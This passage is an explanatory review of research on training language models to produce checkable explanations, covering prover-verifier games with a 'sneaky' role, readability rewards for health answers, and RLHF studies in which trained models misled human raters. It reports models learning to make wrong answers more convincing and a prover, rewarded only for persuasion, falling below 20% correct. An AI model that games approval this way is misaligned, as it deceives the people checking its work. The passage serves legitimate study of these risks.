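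The accuracy lost by training for clarity may also be smaller than it looks. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so training it to write clearly could also disrupt its problem-solving. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without regard to clarity and having a second turn the solution into an explanation.

### A translator for a fixed answer

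Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. They then trained a translator to play two roles against a small verifier. In the faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, and in the sneaky role, it argued for a wrong one.

The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 maths problems right and the faithful translator got 56.9%, so the rewriting barely lowered accuracy. A model that Kim and Lee trained with their own version of the older method got 22.3%.

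The comparison probably overstates the translator's advantage. Kim and Lee's version of the older method had to write its explanation without being able to work out the answer first, and they acknowledge that this could be another main reason for its low score. They also used small, old models and did not test the explanations on people. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but this doesn't show that readers caught more mistakes.

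The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, including when that answer was wrong. With a solver that gets 43 of 100 problems wrong, nearly all 43 wrong answers end up in the translations. If the solver gives the area of the bathroom floor as 100 square feet, a faithful translation has to give the same figure. A clear line such as "0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5" could help a reader notice the mistake, but a smooth explanation could make 100 look right.

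Kim and Lee define faithfulness by the final answer alone, so the translator can change the solver's steps and still count as faithful. It could remove the solver's mistake about the tile and reach 100 through a different one. A reader who spotted the new mistake would be right to doubt the answer, but would not learn where the solver went wrong.

The rewards also leave a problem when the solver is wrong. In the theoretical game, the faithful translator still earns more for a more convincing explanation, just as the sneaky one does. In the actual training, Kim and Lee penalized very convincing translations of wrong answers, but they gave a larger fixed penalty to translations that were less convincing than average. A translator with a wrong answer would therefore do best by being slightly more convincing than average. A developer who wants readers to catch the solver's mistakes could instead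 reward translations that make wrong answers easier to reject.

### Rewarding readable text

A readability reward needs neither a rater nor the right answer, because software can calculate it from the text. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, used one to train models that answer health questions from the public:

Reward = −(α × |grade − 6| + β × share of technical terms + γ × triviality)

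"Grade" is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, and triviality is 1 for an answer without substance and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The highest possible reward is zero, which goes to a substantial answer written at grade 6 with no technical terms.

The more effective of two training methods lowered the answers' reading grade by an average of 41.4% and their share of technical terms by 73.3%. To measure accuracy, the researchers had another AI model use each answer to respond to a multiple-choice question. This tests whether the text contains the necessary information, but not whether a patient would reject a wrong answer.

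The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly for two of the models. "Asked" means the researchers only instructed the model to write at a grade 6 level without jargon, and "trained" means they used the more effective training method.

| Type of question | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Asked | Trained | Qwen 2.5 7B: original | Asked | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
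| Advice | 72.3 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 85.5 | 69.8 | 75.5 |
| Facts | 71.6 | 74.6 | 68.0 | 79.3 | 69.2 | 76.3 |
| Definitions | 91.0 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 92.5 | 85.1 | 91.0 |
| Reasons | 76.8 | 82.6 | 75.4 | 86.2 | 79.7 | 82.6 |

Both models lost accuracy on all four types of question after training. For Llama, the simple request was the better choice because it already brought the answers close to grade 6 and kept more of the information. Training mostly removed more technical terms.

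Training Qwen with a readability reward worked better than a crude instruction to write simply, though training still reduced accuracy somewhat. When given the instruction, Qwen wrote well below the target level, between grades 3.6 and 5.0, and lost a lot of information. The reward penalized text that was too simple as well as text that was too hard, which may have limited the loss.

The original answer to one question about cholesterol drugs named several classes of drug. After training, the model still mentioned statins but replaced the names of the others, including fibrates, niacin and bile-acid sequestrants, with a single general statement. A patient prescribed a fibrate could no longer use the answer to confirm that fibrates are cholesterol drugs. The reward encourages this kind of omission because it penalizes technical terms such as the names of drug classes.

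The trade-off also appears when developers start from accuracy. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) reports that requiring AI-written health summaries to stick closely to the patient's record raised their reading grade substantially. When the model could also look up medical information, it used nearly twice as many medical terms and the grade rose a little further. Part of that rise may only reflect the long words that readability formulas count, since the sentences stayed about the same length.

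### Rewarding a rater's approval

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to reward responses that people approve of. A reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the main model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly tested how RLHF affects people's ability to detect errors. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups saw the model's work from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

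For the story questions, the researchers tried one reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and another that imitated general preferences between chatbot responses. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False acceptances before training | False acceptances after training |
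|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, people's overall approval rate rose by only 6 points, which suggests that they also accepted fewer of the right answers. If so, they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and any greater willingness to accept answers does not fully explain the rise in false acceptances.

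The raters seemed to be trying just as hard. They used the full three minutes for the stories both times, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. According to Wen and colleagues, the wrong answers had become more coherent and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Both cases used reinforcement learning, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

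### Bugs in the approval experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in that paper's code. In the story task, the reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the story.

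The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. The reviewers estimated that this was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Such a model can hardly learn to be right more often, but it can learn to argue better for a guess. When the reviewers ran the original set-up themselves, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

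Chandna and colleagues then corrected the experiment with general preferences. They gave both models the whole story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%; in the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%. Reward and accuracy rose together, so the researchers found no sign that the model was learning to score well with the reward model at the expense of accuracy.

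When the reviewers cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern may therefore have depended not just on the missing text but also on the older model or on having to answer before reasoning. The reviewers did not test these two factors separately.

Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to represent people who can't check everything. That fairly describes many raters, and weaker readers in general. But the paper did not mention the missing stories, and a developer who wanted accurate answers would normally let the model being trained read the text it is asked about.

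### What survives of the result

The re-examination does not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues had trained, because it did not repeat that part of the study. It also did not correct two of the three experiments, the ones that produced the figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points.

Those figures are still poor estimates of the effects of ordinary RLHF. The reward model in the first experiment had not seen the stories either. The programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check.

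The broader concern that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead does not depend on these experiments, and Chandna and colleagues accept it. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o had already shown that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In the study of verifiability scores, AI raters also caught fewer wrong answers after preference optimization.

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version of their game without roles, in which the prover earned its reward only for convincing the verifier, whether its answer was right or wrong. They continued training until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, which shows how far approval and correctness can diverge. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes usually delayed this collapse in accuracy, and some of the larger verifiers eventually prevented it for the full length of training. The flawed pilot found no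 clear change in how well people judged these solutions.

A developer who relies on approval can therefore reduce the risk by giving raters the material they need to check an answer and regularly testing them on answers known to be right or wrong. The same test would help settle the dispute. Chandna and colleagues have shown that their corrected model answers more questions correctly, but nobody has measured how often people accept its wrong answers.
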